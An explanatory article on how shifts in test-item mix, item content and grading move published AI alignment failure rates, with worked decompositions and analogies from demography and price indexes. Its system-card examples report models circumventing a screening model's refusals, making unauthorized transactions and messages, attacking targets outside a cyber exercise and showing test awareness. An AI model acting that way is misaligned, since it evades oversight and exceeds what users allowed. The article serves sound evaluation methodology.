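# Separating real change in model alignment from changes in the test items

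## How an alignment score can move when the model has not changed

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. The tester gives the model many prompts or simulated tasks and counts the responses that show some unwanted behavior, such as helping with a violent plan or falsely reporting that work is finished. Companies that build language models run these evaluations before a release and publish the results in an accompanying document called a system card. New models now come out within months of each other, so a reader who wants to know whether models are getting safer will naturally compare the scores in successive cards.

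An alignment score depends on the test as well as on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two results for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on nominally the same test. Each run starts just after a second model, which screens risky commands, has refused one. The test measures how often Sol tries to get around the refusal. The main text, dated September 3, reports that Sol did so in 5% of runs, and an appendix dated September 22 reports 7.3%. For the appendix, OpenAI ran "slightly updated versions" of this test and four others. Chance may explain part of the difference, since a model does not respond identically every time. But someone who saw only the two figures could easily conclude that Sol had become less aligned in under three weeks.

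### Items, categories and the crude rate

An item is a single prompt, conversation or simulated scenario on which the tester scores the model's behavior. Items of one kind form a category, such as agentic coding tasks (in which the model acts on a computer by itself) or requests about self-harm. The mix is the share of all items that falls in each category.

The failure rate is the share of scored responses that show the unwanted behavior, so lower is better. Many system cards print the complement, the share of safe responses; a safety score of 0.90 is a failure rate of 10%. The failure rate within one category is its category rate. The failure rate over all items together, with no adjustment for the mix, is the crude rate. If category $i$ has share $w_i$ and category rate $r_i$, then

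$$\text{crude rate} = \sum_i w_i \, r_i$$

The crude failure rate is the sum of each category's share of the items multiplied by its failure rate. This equals the total number of failures divided by the number of items. The word "crude" comes from demography, where the crude death rate is deaths divided by population, and age groups correspond to the categories here.

Under the formula, the crude rate always lies between the lowest and highest category rates, and the mix determines where. If a model fails equally often in every category, the mix has no effect. The further apart the category rates are, the more a change in the mix can change the crude rate.

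In alignment tests, rates can differ widely between categories. OpenAI put Sol through simulated office work and found misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of cases overall, but the category rates ranged from 0.4% for circumventing restrictions to 38.0% for unauthorized transactions. Moving a tenth of a test's items from a category with the lowest rate to one with the highest would add nearly 4 percentage points to the crude rate. The mix of items can even determine which of two models scores better. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher overall rate than Sol, at 19.7%. Its rate was lower than Sol's for unauthorized transactions (33.5% against 38.0%) and higher for unauthorized messages to outsiders (15.6% against 12.9%), so a test with more purchases and fewer emails could well have given Luna the lower overall rate.

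### A better model with a worse score

In an invented example, a developer releases Model A and later Model B. The test has two categories of items, ordinary and hard, and the developer adds hard items between the releases.

| | Ordinary items: failure rate | Hard items: failure rate | Mix (ordinary/hard) | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 80/20 | 5.6% |
| Model B | 1% | 15% | 50/50 | 8.0% |

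Suppose models A and B take different tests, each with 1,000 items. A fails 16 of 800 ordinary items (2%) and 40 of 200 hard ones (20%), for a total of 56 failures. B fails 5 of 500 ordinary items (1%) and 75 of 500 hard ones (15%), for a total of 80. B has a lower failure rate on both kinds of item but more failures overall, because its test has more hard items.

Model A, unchanged, would score 11.0% on B's test (half of 2% plus half of 20%). If the developer published that number next to the old 5.6%, the model's failure rate would appear to have nearly doubled. The reversal would also occur with fewer hard items, since at these category rates B scores worse than A's 5.6% whenever hard items make up more than about a third of its test.

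This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces the idea to G. Udny Yule, who warned in 1903 of fallacies from "the mixing of distinct records". E. H. Simpson's 1951 paper added the less well-known point that the pooled figures are sometimes the right ones. Simpson imagined a baby playing with a pack of cards and making the red cards and court cards dirtier because it preferred them. The full pack has no link between color and rank, but sorting it into clean and dirty cards creates one within each pile, because color and rank both affected how dirty a card became. By contrast, when the results of a medical treatment are grouped by patients' sex, the figures within each sex show the treatment's real effect,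 because sex comes before the outcome.

The medical case is the closer match for a test set. The developer chooses the share of hard items and the model does not affect it, so the fair comparison is within categories. The right comparison is less clear in live use, because people may bring harder tasks to a model that is more capable, and the mix of tasks is then partly a result of the release.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how far the mix of subjects moves scores in practice. The researchers drew test sets of 1,000 questions from one large pool, using four sampling schemes that weighted subjects differently, and repeated this 100 times for 15 openly available models. A model's accuracy differed between schemes by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English (maximum 4.95) and 4.95 in Korean (maximum 7.25). The ranking reversed for 29.5% of model pairs between science questions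 and questions on art and sports. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which covers 19 benchmarks, reports that trimming overrepresented subject areas shifted overall scores substantially where performance was uneven across areas and much less where it was even, as the formula predicts. Both papers mainly concern capabilities rather than alignment, but given category rates as scattered as Sol's, there is no reason to expect alignment scores to be steadier.

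### What can move a score

A published failure rate can change from one release to the next for four reasons:

- the model behaves differently;
- the mix between categories has changed;
- the items within a category have changed;
- the measuring conditions have changed, for example the grader, the time limit or the reasoning effort (how long the model may think before it answers).

Changes to the test items within a category are easy to miss because the category keeps its name and its share of the test. OpenAI's older standard test of disallowed requests had become saturated, meaning that recent models scored too close to perfect for the test to distinguish them. OpenAI therefore introduced a harder set for the same kinds of request. The same model will probably score worse on the new set than on the old one, even though both scores appear under the same heading.

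Small edits to a test item can affect the score just as much. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the task description did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). OpenAI reports that this fell to 2 of 500 after the institute reworded the description to rule out the internet more explicitly, though a summary table would list both versions as the same test.

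When the items inside a category change, the mix of subcategories often changes too, and using finer categories can reveal this. The Danish statistician H. Westergaard gave an early example in 1882, which Keiding and Clayton reproduce. In the years Westergaard studied, 341 Danish doctors died, compared with 301 expected from the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the doctors looked healthy. Westergaard advised subdividing until further division no longer changes the result. A test builder can follow that advice only up to a point, because dividing 500 items into 50 categories leaves only ten in each.

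Measuring conditions can produce shifts as large as any of these:

- Instructions: Sol's 18.8% in the office simulations fell to 8.0% when OpenAI showed the model the policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which users get by default.
- Reasoning effort: Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning voiced awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and in 50.6% at the maximum.
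- Grading: in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) the failure rate on hateful content is 13.2%, against 5.7% for the model before it. OpenAI looked into the score and traced it to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a drop in a measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning. After reading samples by hand, OpenAI judged that much of the drop came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader.

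Sometimes several conditions change at once. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% in the March 2026 card. In the April card, after OpenAI updated its implementation of the test, the same model scored 55.7% before adjustment for length. Its answers were also about a third shorter on average, which suggests that the settings or model version differed too. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models. In the Astra card, it also advises against directly comparing scores with those from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

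The methods in the following sections deal with changes in the mix and in the items. They assume that every model is measured with the same grader and the same limits. If the grader has changed too, reweighting the categories will not repair the comparison.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, acknowledges that disagreement between an old and a new test set does not alone show whether the model or the test is responsible. It proposes a rule of thumb that disagreement concentrated in a few kinds of item suggests a difference in how the test was built, while disagreement spread evenly over all kinds suggests a change in the model. This is a reasonable starting point, but either inference can be wrong. A developer who trains a model specifically on self-harm conversations may change its behavior in that category alone, and a stricter grader can raise the failure rate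 in every category.

### Two different questions

"Safer" can mean that a new model behaves better than its predecessor in the same situations, or that failures now occur less often in use. Both meanings are legitimate, and a model can be safer in one sense but less safe in the other.

Suppose the two mixes in the example describe real traffic, because users have started to bring harder tasks. Failures have then really risen, from 56 to 80 per 1,000 conversations. A team that handles complaints needs to know that, and the crude rate from representative live traffic is the right figure for it. The same figure would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the new training worked. The training did work, because Model B is less likely to fail on each kind of task.

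A model's failure rate on difficult test prompts can be much higher than its estimated failure rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult prompts about harassment. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy in traffic like that of GPT-5.5's predecessor. The first percentage is a share of difficult harassment prompts and the second is a share of all turns on any subject, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful.

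Evaluators can use realistic tasks and still keep the situations the same. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, held each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both Sol and Astra produce that turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Because both models received the same tasks, a different mix of tasks cannot explain the gap. Monitoring real usage would also have picked up any change in what employees asked each model to do, and OpenAI cites avoiding this confounding as a reason for the design. The result still describes past work inside one company, and OpenAI does not present it as a direct measure of safety among outside customers.

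### Death rates and prices

Demographers and price statisticians met this problem long before anyone tested a language model, because they could not choose the mix of ages in a district or the mix of goods that shoppers bought. In 1844 the actuary F. G. P. Neison objected to a proposal to compare the health of English districts by average age at death, arguing that no two districts have the same distribution of ages. Household spending raises the same difficulty. It is the sum of price times quantity over all goods, so it can rise because prices went up or because the household bought more. Yule remarked in 1934 that an average fall in mortality is the same sort of quantity as an index number of prices. Thirty years later, as Keiding and Clayton recount, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa expressed the parallel in formulas, with death rates in place of prices and age structure in place of quantities.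 In an alignment test, the category rates correspond to the prices and the mix of test items to the quantities, so the demographers' method for splitting a change into a part due to each applies directly. An AI developer can often also run last year's model on this year's test, an option Neison lacked.

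## Splitting a change in the score into behavior and mix

Kitagawa (1955) showed how to split a change in the crude rate into a behavior component, which comes from changes in the category rates, and a mix component, which comes from changes in each category's share of the test items. The two components add up exactly to the total change. The calculation uses only the category rates and shares, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out, so it doesn't require individual records. An outsider can do it from two system cards if each card gives the failure rate and number of items for every category.

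### Two routes from the old score to the new one

In the example of Models A and B, combining each model's category rates with each mix gives four crude rates:

| | A's mix (80/20) | B's mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| A's category rates (2% and 20%) | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| B's category rates (1% and 15%) | 3.8% | 8.0% |

The rate rose from Model A's published 5.6% to Model B's 8.0%, and how much of the rise is attributed to behavior and how much to mix depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first lowers the rate by 1.8 points to 3.8%, and changing the mix then adds 4.2 points. Changing the mix first raises the rate by 5.4 points to 11.0%, and changing the model then removes 3.0 points. The developer changed both between the releases, so there is no reason to prefer either order. Kitagawa's formula averages the two. This gives a behavior component of −2.4 points (halfway between −1.8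 and −3.0) and a mix component of +4.8 points (halfway between +4.2 and +5.4), which add up to the observed rise of 2.4 points.

In general, with $w_i$ for the share of category $i$ and $r_i$ for its failure rate,

$$\sum_i w_i^B r_i^B - \sum_i w_i^A r_i^A = \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{w_i^A + w_i^B}{2}\,(r_i^B - r_i^A)}_{\text{behavior component}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{r_i^A + r_i^B}{2}\,(w_i^B - w_i^A)}_{\text{mix component}}$$

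Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The cross products $w_i^A r_i^B$ and $w_i^B r_i^A$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only the two crude rates.

The formula weights the change in each category's failure rate by the category's average share of the two mixes, which here is 65% for ordinary items and 35% for hard items. Ordinary items contribute 0.65 × (−1) = −0.65 points to the behavior component and hard items contribute 0.35 × (−5) = −1.75 points, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from the hard items. With only two categories, the mix component is the increase in the hard items' share times the average gap between the failure rates on hard and ordinary items. The share rose by 30 percentage points and the gap averaged 16 points (18 for A and 14 for B), so the mix component is 0.30 × 16 = 4.8 points.

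### Old mix, new mix and price indexes

Averaging the two calculations is a convention, and their results are far apart. The new model's behavior lowered the failure rate by 1.8 points when measured on the old mix of test items and by 3.0 points on the new mix.

Price statisticians have lived with the same pair of answers since the 1870s. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket of goods at new and old prices, and a Paasche index does the same for the new basket. Irving Fisher's index is the geometric mean of the two. With category rates in place of prices and the mix in place of quantities, the formulas are

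$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i^A r_i^B}{\sum_i w_i^A r_i^A} = \frac{3.8}{5.6} = 0.68 \qquad P = \frac{\sum_i w_i^B r_i^B}{\sum_i w_i^B r_i^A} = \frac{8.0}{11.0} = 0.73 \qquad F = \sqrt{L \times P} = 0.70$$

By Fisher's formula, Model B fails about 30% less often than Model A after adjusting for the mix. Swapping the roles of rates and shares in the formula gives an index of 2.03 for the mix. The two indexes multiply to 1.43, which is 8.0 divided by 5.6.

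Which mix shows the larger improvement can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Here the improvement is larger at the new mix in points (3.0 against 1.8) but larger at the old mix as a ratio (a 32% reduction against 27%), because the new mix starts from a much higher failure rate. A statement that "the adjusted failure rate improved by" some figure is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the mix and the scale.

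A Laspeyres price index is usually higher than the Paasche index, because shoppers buy less of goods whose prices have risen. Here the Laspeyres index is lower, because the developer added more hard items, which had the smaller proportional improvement (a quarter, against a half for ordinary items). Which index is higher depends on which items the developer chose to add, so the usual pattern from price statistics doesn't apply.

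If every category rate moves in the same direction, the mix affects only the size of the measured change. If the rates move in opposite directions, the mix can determine whether the score improves or worsens. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. Each question was asked plainly and again inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. GPT-4 went from answering 21% of the plain questions to 5%, and from 78% to 31% with the jailbreak, so its score would improve under any mix. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8% on plain questions but from 100% to 96% with the jailbreak. Its score would therefore worsen on a test with fewer than 60% jailbreak items and improve on one with more. The GPT-3.5 changes amount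 to six and four answers out of 100, and chance could account for some of that.

### The interaction term

Some analysts prefer to leave the averaging out. They measure the behavior change at the old mix (−1.8 points) and the mix change at the old category rates (+5.4). Those add up to +3.6, which is 1.2 too many, so a third part is needed:

$$\sum_i (w_i^B - w_i^A)(r_i^B - r_i^A) = (-0.30)(-1) + (0.30)(-5) = -1.2$$

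This is the interaction term. It is negative because the failure rate fell most on hard items, which also became a larger share of the test. If the rate had fallen by the same number of points in both categories, the term would be zero no matter how much the mix changed.

Kitagawa gave both a two-part and a three-part version of the method, and statisticians still disagree about which to use. Much of the argument has been among economists, who study wage gaps with a regression method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives the same numbers as Kitagawa's when the outcome is yes or no, each case falls in exactly one category, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Pass/fail alignment tests meet the first two conditions, so the economists' arguments apply to them.

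The usual complaint about the interaction term is that its sign depends on the starting point. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, writes out the three parts from each group's viewpoint, adding the interaction term in one version and subtracting it in the other. With the same models and tests, starting from Model B's mix and rates splits the example into −3.0 for behavior, +4.2 for mix and +1.2 for interaction.

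Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the U.S. Census Bureau, argues for splitting the interaction term equally between rates and composition, which gives Kitagawa's two-part formula. The American birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988. With 1940 as the reference, changes in birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the age and sex structure for 0.620, which together exceed the actual fall by 0.024. With the averages of the two years as the reference, the parts are 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to the actual fall. Das Gupta sees no reason to favor 1940, and considers the average over the period a natural reference because, as Kitagawa wrote, "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent".

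Das Gupta also writes the crude rate as a sum of separate effects and an interaction, and requires the interaction values to sum to zero across the two populations. The interaction then cancels from the difference between them. The algebra is correct, but the requirement amounts to choosing the midpoint as the reference, and the choice of reference is what is in dispute.

*Decomposition of Differences* (Iams and Thornton, 1975) uses 1960 census data to show that ignoring the interaction can influence results. *A general decomposition formula with interaction effects* (Biewen, 2014) makes the stronger claim that interactions may be a real feature of what happened, which other decompositions overlook. The A/B example supports both papers in that the handling of the interaction changes the relative importance of the factors. The mix effect is three times the size of the behavior effect if Model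 A is the reference, twice the size with averages and 1.4 times if Model B is the reference. Das Gupta holds that dividing the interaction among the factors does not alter conclusions about their relative importance, and for the birth rate it hardly does. But when a test's mix moves by 30 points between releases, the interaction is too large to treat as rounding error.

The third term exists because the mix and the model each change in a single step. Vaupel and Canudas Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, work with continuous change, where the product rule of calculus gives only two terms, one for the rates and one for the composition. Demographers with yearly data can approximate continuous change, but a developer has only the old model and the new one, with no versions in between.

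The simplest remedy for a published alignment trend is to report the behavior change at both the old and the new item mix. A reader who has −1.8 and −3.0 can average them to get Kitagawa's figure or subtract them to get the interaction, and can also see how much the result depends on the convention.

### More than two things changing at once

Das Gupta's main contribution was to extend the averaging to any number of factors. Three factors can be changed in six different orders, and the effect of each factor is its average effect over those six orders.

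Suppose that Model B's release also brought a stricter grader, which marks one and a half times as many responses as failures in every category. The published rate would go from 5.6% to 12.0%, a rise of 6.4 points. The behavior component now averages the difference between the two models over four situations:

| | Old grader, old mix | Old grader, new mix | New grader, old mix | New grader, new mix |
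|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.6% | 11.0% | 8.4% | 16.5% |
| Model B | 3.8% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 12.0% |
| Difference | −1.8 | −3.0 | −2.7 | −4.5 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The weights come from counting the six orders in which the model, the mix and the grader can change. The model changes first in two of them, when the grader and the mix are both old, and last in two, when both are new. In the other two it changes second, once after the mix and once after the grader. The weighted average for the model is −3.05 points. The same procedure gives +5.95 for the mix and +3.50 for the grader, and the three add up to 6.4.

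The behavior component was −2.4 points under the old grader. The models have not changed since, but a stricter grader counts more failures, so the same improvement is larger in points. Fisher's ratio is still 0.70 because this grader multiplies every rate by the same factor, which is one reason to report a ratio alongside the points. A developer needs both models' category rates under both graders to fill in such a table, and can get them by regrading stored responses.

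The mix of items in a test can also vary in more than one respect, such as subject and language. Kitagawa's own data had two such factors, migration and time in the labor force. Men in Los Angeles had held an average of 3.145 jobs in the 1940s, and men in Philadelphia 2.379. In Das Gupta's reworking, 0.330 of the 0.766 gap comes from the larger share of migrants in Los Angeles, 0.024 from differences in time in the labor force, and 0.412 from different rates within the groups. Kitagawa had left 7% of the gap as a joint effect of the two factors, and Das Gupta divided it equally between them. Dividing joint effects becomes more useful as the number of factors grows, since four factors produce 11 interaction terms.

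### How the choice of categories changes the split

Kitagawa called the component due to changed rates the "residual", which is apt because it includes everything the categories do not capture. For example, if a developer replaces the hard items with harder ones and keeps the mix at 80/20, Model A's rate on hard items might rise from 20% to 30%, which would raise its crude rate from 5.6% to 7.6%. The mix component would be zero and the behavior component +2.0 percentage points, even though the model had not changed.

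Categories that are too broad can even give the behavior component the wrong sign. Suppose that the hard items in the A/B example came in two kinds, chat and agentic, and that the developer kept separate counts:

| | Model A: failures/items | Model B: failures/items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16/800 (2%) | 5/500 (1%) |
| Hard, chat | 10/100 (10%) | 54/450 (12%) |
| Hard, agentic | 30/100 (30%) | 21/50 (42%) |
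| All items | 56/1,000 (5.6%) | 80/1,000 (8.0%) |

The totals match the original example, including overall failure rates on hard items of 20% for Model A and 15% for Model B. But Model B is worse than Model A on both kinds of hard item. It looked better on hard items only because 90% of its hard items were chat items, on which both models fail less. Going from two categories to three changes the behavior component from −2.4 to +0.8 points and the mix component from +4.8 to +1.6. This time the weights don't matter much, since behavior is worse at both the old mix (+0.6) and the new one (+1.0).

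Das Gupta's manual gives a real example of such a reversal. In the United States in 1960, the death rate in the first weeks of life was 8.91 per 1,000 births higher for non-White babies than for White babies. After adjustment for birth weight and the mother's age, the non-White rate was 1.50 lower. Birth weight contributed 10.19 points to the gap. The adjusted figure does not show that non-White babies had no disadvantage, because low birth weight may itself result from poverty or poor care in pregnancy. Das Gupta warns that the effects in a decomposition are not necessarily causal.

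Testers can make the same mistake in an alignment test if they sort items into categories that depend on what the model does. For example, in a simulated conversation where a second model plays the user, the model being tested may make the conversation more dangerous by handling the opening badly. If testers then sort conversations by how dangerous they became, part of the model's failure will show up as a change in the mix. Testers can avoid this if they sort items by features fixed before the model responds, such as the opening prompt or the available tools.

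Finer categories also leave fewer items in each, and a few different answers would shift Model B's 42% by several points. So a developer should settle the categories before seeing the results. Someone choosing afterward could pick whichever plausible division makes the behavior component look best.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The study that tested GPT-4 on sensitive questions became famous for its result on prime numbers. In the study's first version, from July 2023, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Confino (2023) reported the figures as 98% and 2% in the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*. Many users who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took the figures as proof.

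Narayanan and Kapoor noticed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way, which explains why its accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8% in the first version of the study. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models were mostly guessing, and that the study was evidence of changed behavior but not of lost ability.

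Chen and colleagues revised the paper on August 1, adding 500 random composites to the 500 primes. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The 2024 journal version of *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* also gives 84% for March. In the revised paper's June results, correctly identified composites made up 49.9% of all answers, and primes wrongly called composite made up 48.8%. (The paper gives the sum as 99.7%, but it is 98.7%.) The June version was therefore right on 2.4% of primes, as in the first paper, and on 99.8% of composites. If the March version was again right on 97.6% of primes, it must have been right on about 70% of composites to score 84.0% overall.

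These category rates give the apparent change for any mix. The figures below are accuracies, so higher is better:

| Test | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| Half primes, half composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Numbers picked at random from 1,000 to 20,000 | about 73% | about 89% | about +16 |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. About 11% of the numbers in the range the original primes came from are prime. GPT-4 would have appeared to improve on any test in which less than about 24% of the numbers were prime.

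Within each version of the paper, the March and June models took the same test, so the mix component is zero and the whole change counts as behavior. This is correct, since GPT-4 had begun to answer differently. Its average response to these questions had shrunk from 821 characters to about 4 because it no longer wrote out any steps. But the mix determined the apparent size and direction of the change. Between the two versions of the paper, the score of the unchanged June model rose from 2.4% to 51.1% entirely because of the mix.

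The choice of composites also mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Between 1,000 and 20,000, about 19 in 20 composites have such a factor, and more than half are even. These easy cases probably account for much of the March version's 70% on random composites. On the harder composites, it was almost always wrong, and its advantage over the June version mostly disappeared. Both tests were half primes and half composites, so splitting the items into those two categories would not have revealed the difference between the tests.

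Overall accuracy would not have been a good measure of whether GPT-4 could recognize primes, however the primes and composites were weighted. A program that always answered "composite" would score 0% on the first test, 50% on a balanced one and 89% on random numbers. The June version was right on 2.4% of primes and 99.8% of composites, which shows that it almost always answered "composite".

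## Choosing a standard mix and reweighting results to it

A developer who wants one comparable figure per model can choose a standard mix before seeing the results and apply every model's category rates to it. Demographers call this direct standardization. If $s_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the standard mix and $r_i$ is the model's failure rate there, then

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \sum_i s_i \, r_i$$

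With a standard mix of 80% ordinary and 20% hard items, Model B's adjusted rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.8%, compared with a crude rate of 8.0%. Model A stays at 5.6% because its test already had that mix.

A standard mix becomes more useful as the series grows. Kitagawa's formula averages the mixes of the two tests being compared, so the weights differ for each pair of models. As a result, the behavior components from A to B and from B to a later Model C may not add up to the component from A to C. The changes always add up when all three models' results are reweighted to the same standard mix.

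### Four candidates

The standard mix can come from the first edition of the test, from current use, from equal weights or from a judgment about harm. The table below is for a hypothetical case in which hard tasks make up 5% of current use and a failure on a hard task does ten times as much harm as a failure on an ordinary one.

| Standard | Question it answers | Ordinary/hard | Model A | Model B | B relative to A |
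|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | Has behavior improved on the situations tested at the start? | 80/20 | 5.6% | 3.8% | −32% |
| Current use | How often would each model fail on today's tasks? | 95/5 | 2.9% | 1.7% | −41% |
| Equal weights | How does each model do in the average category? | 50/50 | 11.0% | 8.0% | −27% |
| Current use × severity | How much harm would the failures do? | 66/34 | 8.2% | 5.8% | −29% |

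Model B fails half as often as Model A on ordinary items and three quarters as often on hard ones, so any standard mix of the two will show a reduction in failures of between 25% and 50%. When a new model is better in one category and worse in another, as GPT-3.5 was on sensitive questions with and without a jailbreak, the choice of mix can determine whether the overall result shows an improvement.

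Using the first edition's mix as the standard leaves the early figures in the series unchanged, and the developer cannot have picked it to make a later model look better. But it gives no weight to categories that did not exist at the time. A standard from 2023, for example, would probably give little or no weight to agents that run for hours on a user's computer.

A standard mix based on current use, usually estimated from live traffic, is the natural choice for measuring what users experience, but it is poor at detecting changes in rare dangers. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns a biological weapon, the adjusted rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points when a model went from refusing all such requests to granting all of them.

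Results under equal weights depend on how the developer divides the items into categories, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. In the second version of the previous section's example, the hard items came in two kinds, chat and agentic. Equal weights on the resulting three categories give Model A 14.0% and Model B 18.3%, so Model B now looks worse. The same responses gave 11.0% and 8.0% with two categories.

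Severity weights can keep rare but serious categories from having too little effect on the overall score. But someone has to decide how many rude answers are as bad as one deleted database, and reasonable people will give very different numbers. A developer who uses severity weights should publish them along with the category rates, so readers who disagree can apply their own weights.

### The American change of standard

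Health statisticians have direct experience of what happens when a standard changes. From 1943, American agencies adjusted death rates to the age distribution of the 1940 population. For deaths from 1999 onward they switched to the projected population of 2000, in which people aged 65 and over made up 12.6% instead of 6.8%. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, calculated the same deaths both ways:

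| | 1940 standard | 2000 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000, all causes, 1995 | 503.9 | 918.5 |
| Homicides per 100,000, 1995 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Change in death rate, all causes, 1979–95 | −12.7% | −9.2% |
| Change in cancer death rate, 1979–95 | −0.7% | +3.8% |
| Black death rate divided by white death rate, 1995 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The new standard nearly doubled the overall death rate because it gives more weight to ages at which more people die. Homicide was the only one of the 15 leading causes with a lower rate on the new standard, since its victims tend to be younger. Neither adjusted rate describes the risk in a real population, as the crude rate does (880.0 in 1995). Anderson and Rosenberg warn that an adjusted rate has no meaning by itself and is useful only for comparisons.

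The comparisons changed too, though by less. Cancer mortality fell by 33% among people under 25 and by 20% from 25 to 64, but rose by 15% among people aged 65 and over. These changes almost cancel on the 1940 standard, while on the 2000 standard the rise among older people outweighs the falls. The ratio of Black to white death rates dropped from 1.6 on the 1940 standard to 1.4 on the 2000 standard for a similar reason. It was 2.0 below age 25, 1.9 from 25 to 64 and only 1.1 from 65 up, where the new standard puts more weight. A reader learns more from these three ratios than from either overall figure, neither of which is the true ratio. The trend in the overall ratio over time was nearly the same on both standards.

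The reason for the switch was largely administrative. An expert workshop in 1997 found no compelling technical reason to change, but federal and state agencies were using at least three different standards, which confused the public and made extra work for the states. The CDC's notice, *New Population Standard for Age-Adjusting Death Rates*, warned that old and new rates would not be comparable and that officials would have to recalculate their time series and health targets. The National Center for Health Statistics committed to providing series on the new standard back to 1968, and Hoyert and Anderson (2001) published trend data on it in *Age-adjusted Death Rates*.

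An AI developer who changes the standard mix needs to reweight the results of every earlier model in the series to the new mix. This is simple arithmetic if the developer kept the rates for each category, but impossible if only the adjusted totals survive. The workshop also recommended that any agency switching early publish both versions for a time, and that a working group review the standard at least every ten years. AI tests will need more frequent reviews, but publishing both versions is just as useful for them.

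### Fixed basket or standard of living

A standard mix resembles the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. Economists have long disagreed about whether such an index should measure the change in the cost of the same list of purchases (a fixed-basket index) or the change in what a household must spend to stay equally well off (a cost-of-living index). The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), an expert panel's report for the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, examines the question.

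Supporters of the cost-of-living approach point out that shoppers respond to prices. If beef becomes expensive and a family switches to chicken, an index that keeps pricing the beef will overstate how much more the family needs. In 1996 the Boskin commission, which Congress had set up, estimated that the American index overstated inflation by roughly 1.1 percentage points a year and urged the bureau to move toward a cost-of-living measure. The approach also helps when products change, because it focuses on what buyers value in them.

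The fixed basket is easy to explain, and statisticians can publish the index quickly because they need only new prices and an old list of quantities. Some members of the panel also objected in principle to the alternative, a cost-of-living index. Tastes change, and these members doubted that anyone can define a constant standard of living in an economy whose goods keep changing. The panel agreed on every specific recommendation but not on making the cost of living the sole basis for the index. The National Research Council also observes that the same index is used to adjust pensions, set tax brackets and guide monetary policy, and that each purpose calls for a somewhat different concept.

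Users of AI models substitute as well. Suppose a model sometimes makes purchases without permission, so its users go back to ordering things themselves. The number of failures per conversation will drop, although the model has not changed and its users have lost a service they wanted. Under a standard that follows current use, this would count as progress, but under a fixed mix that still includes purchasing tasks, it would not. A fixed mix has the opposite problem when people start giving an agent work they used to do through chat, because it keeps testing a way of working that few people still use.

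The counterpart of a cost-of-living index would measure how many failures users encounter while holding constant what they get done. There is no agreed measure of what users get done, and the panel members' doubts about a constant standard of living apply at least as strongly to a technology that changes every few months. A fixed mix with announced revisions is more workable for tracking behavior.

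The panel also considered how much each household should count. The official index weights households by how much they spend, so rich households count for more. The alternative is to weight every household equally. A mix based on use requires the same decision. Counting each conversation once gives a company running thousands of agents a day far more influence than a person who asks one question a week, while counting each user once gives them the same influence.

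### How much the mix matters for AI benchmarks

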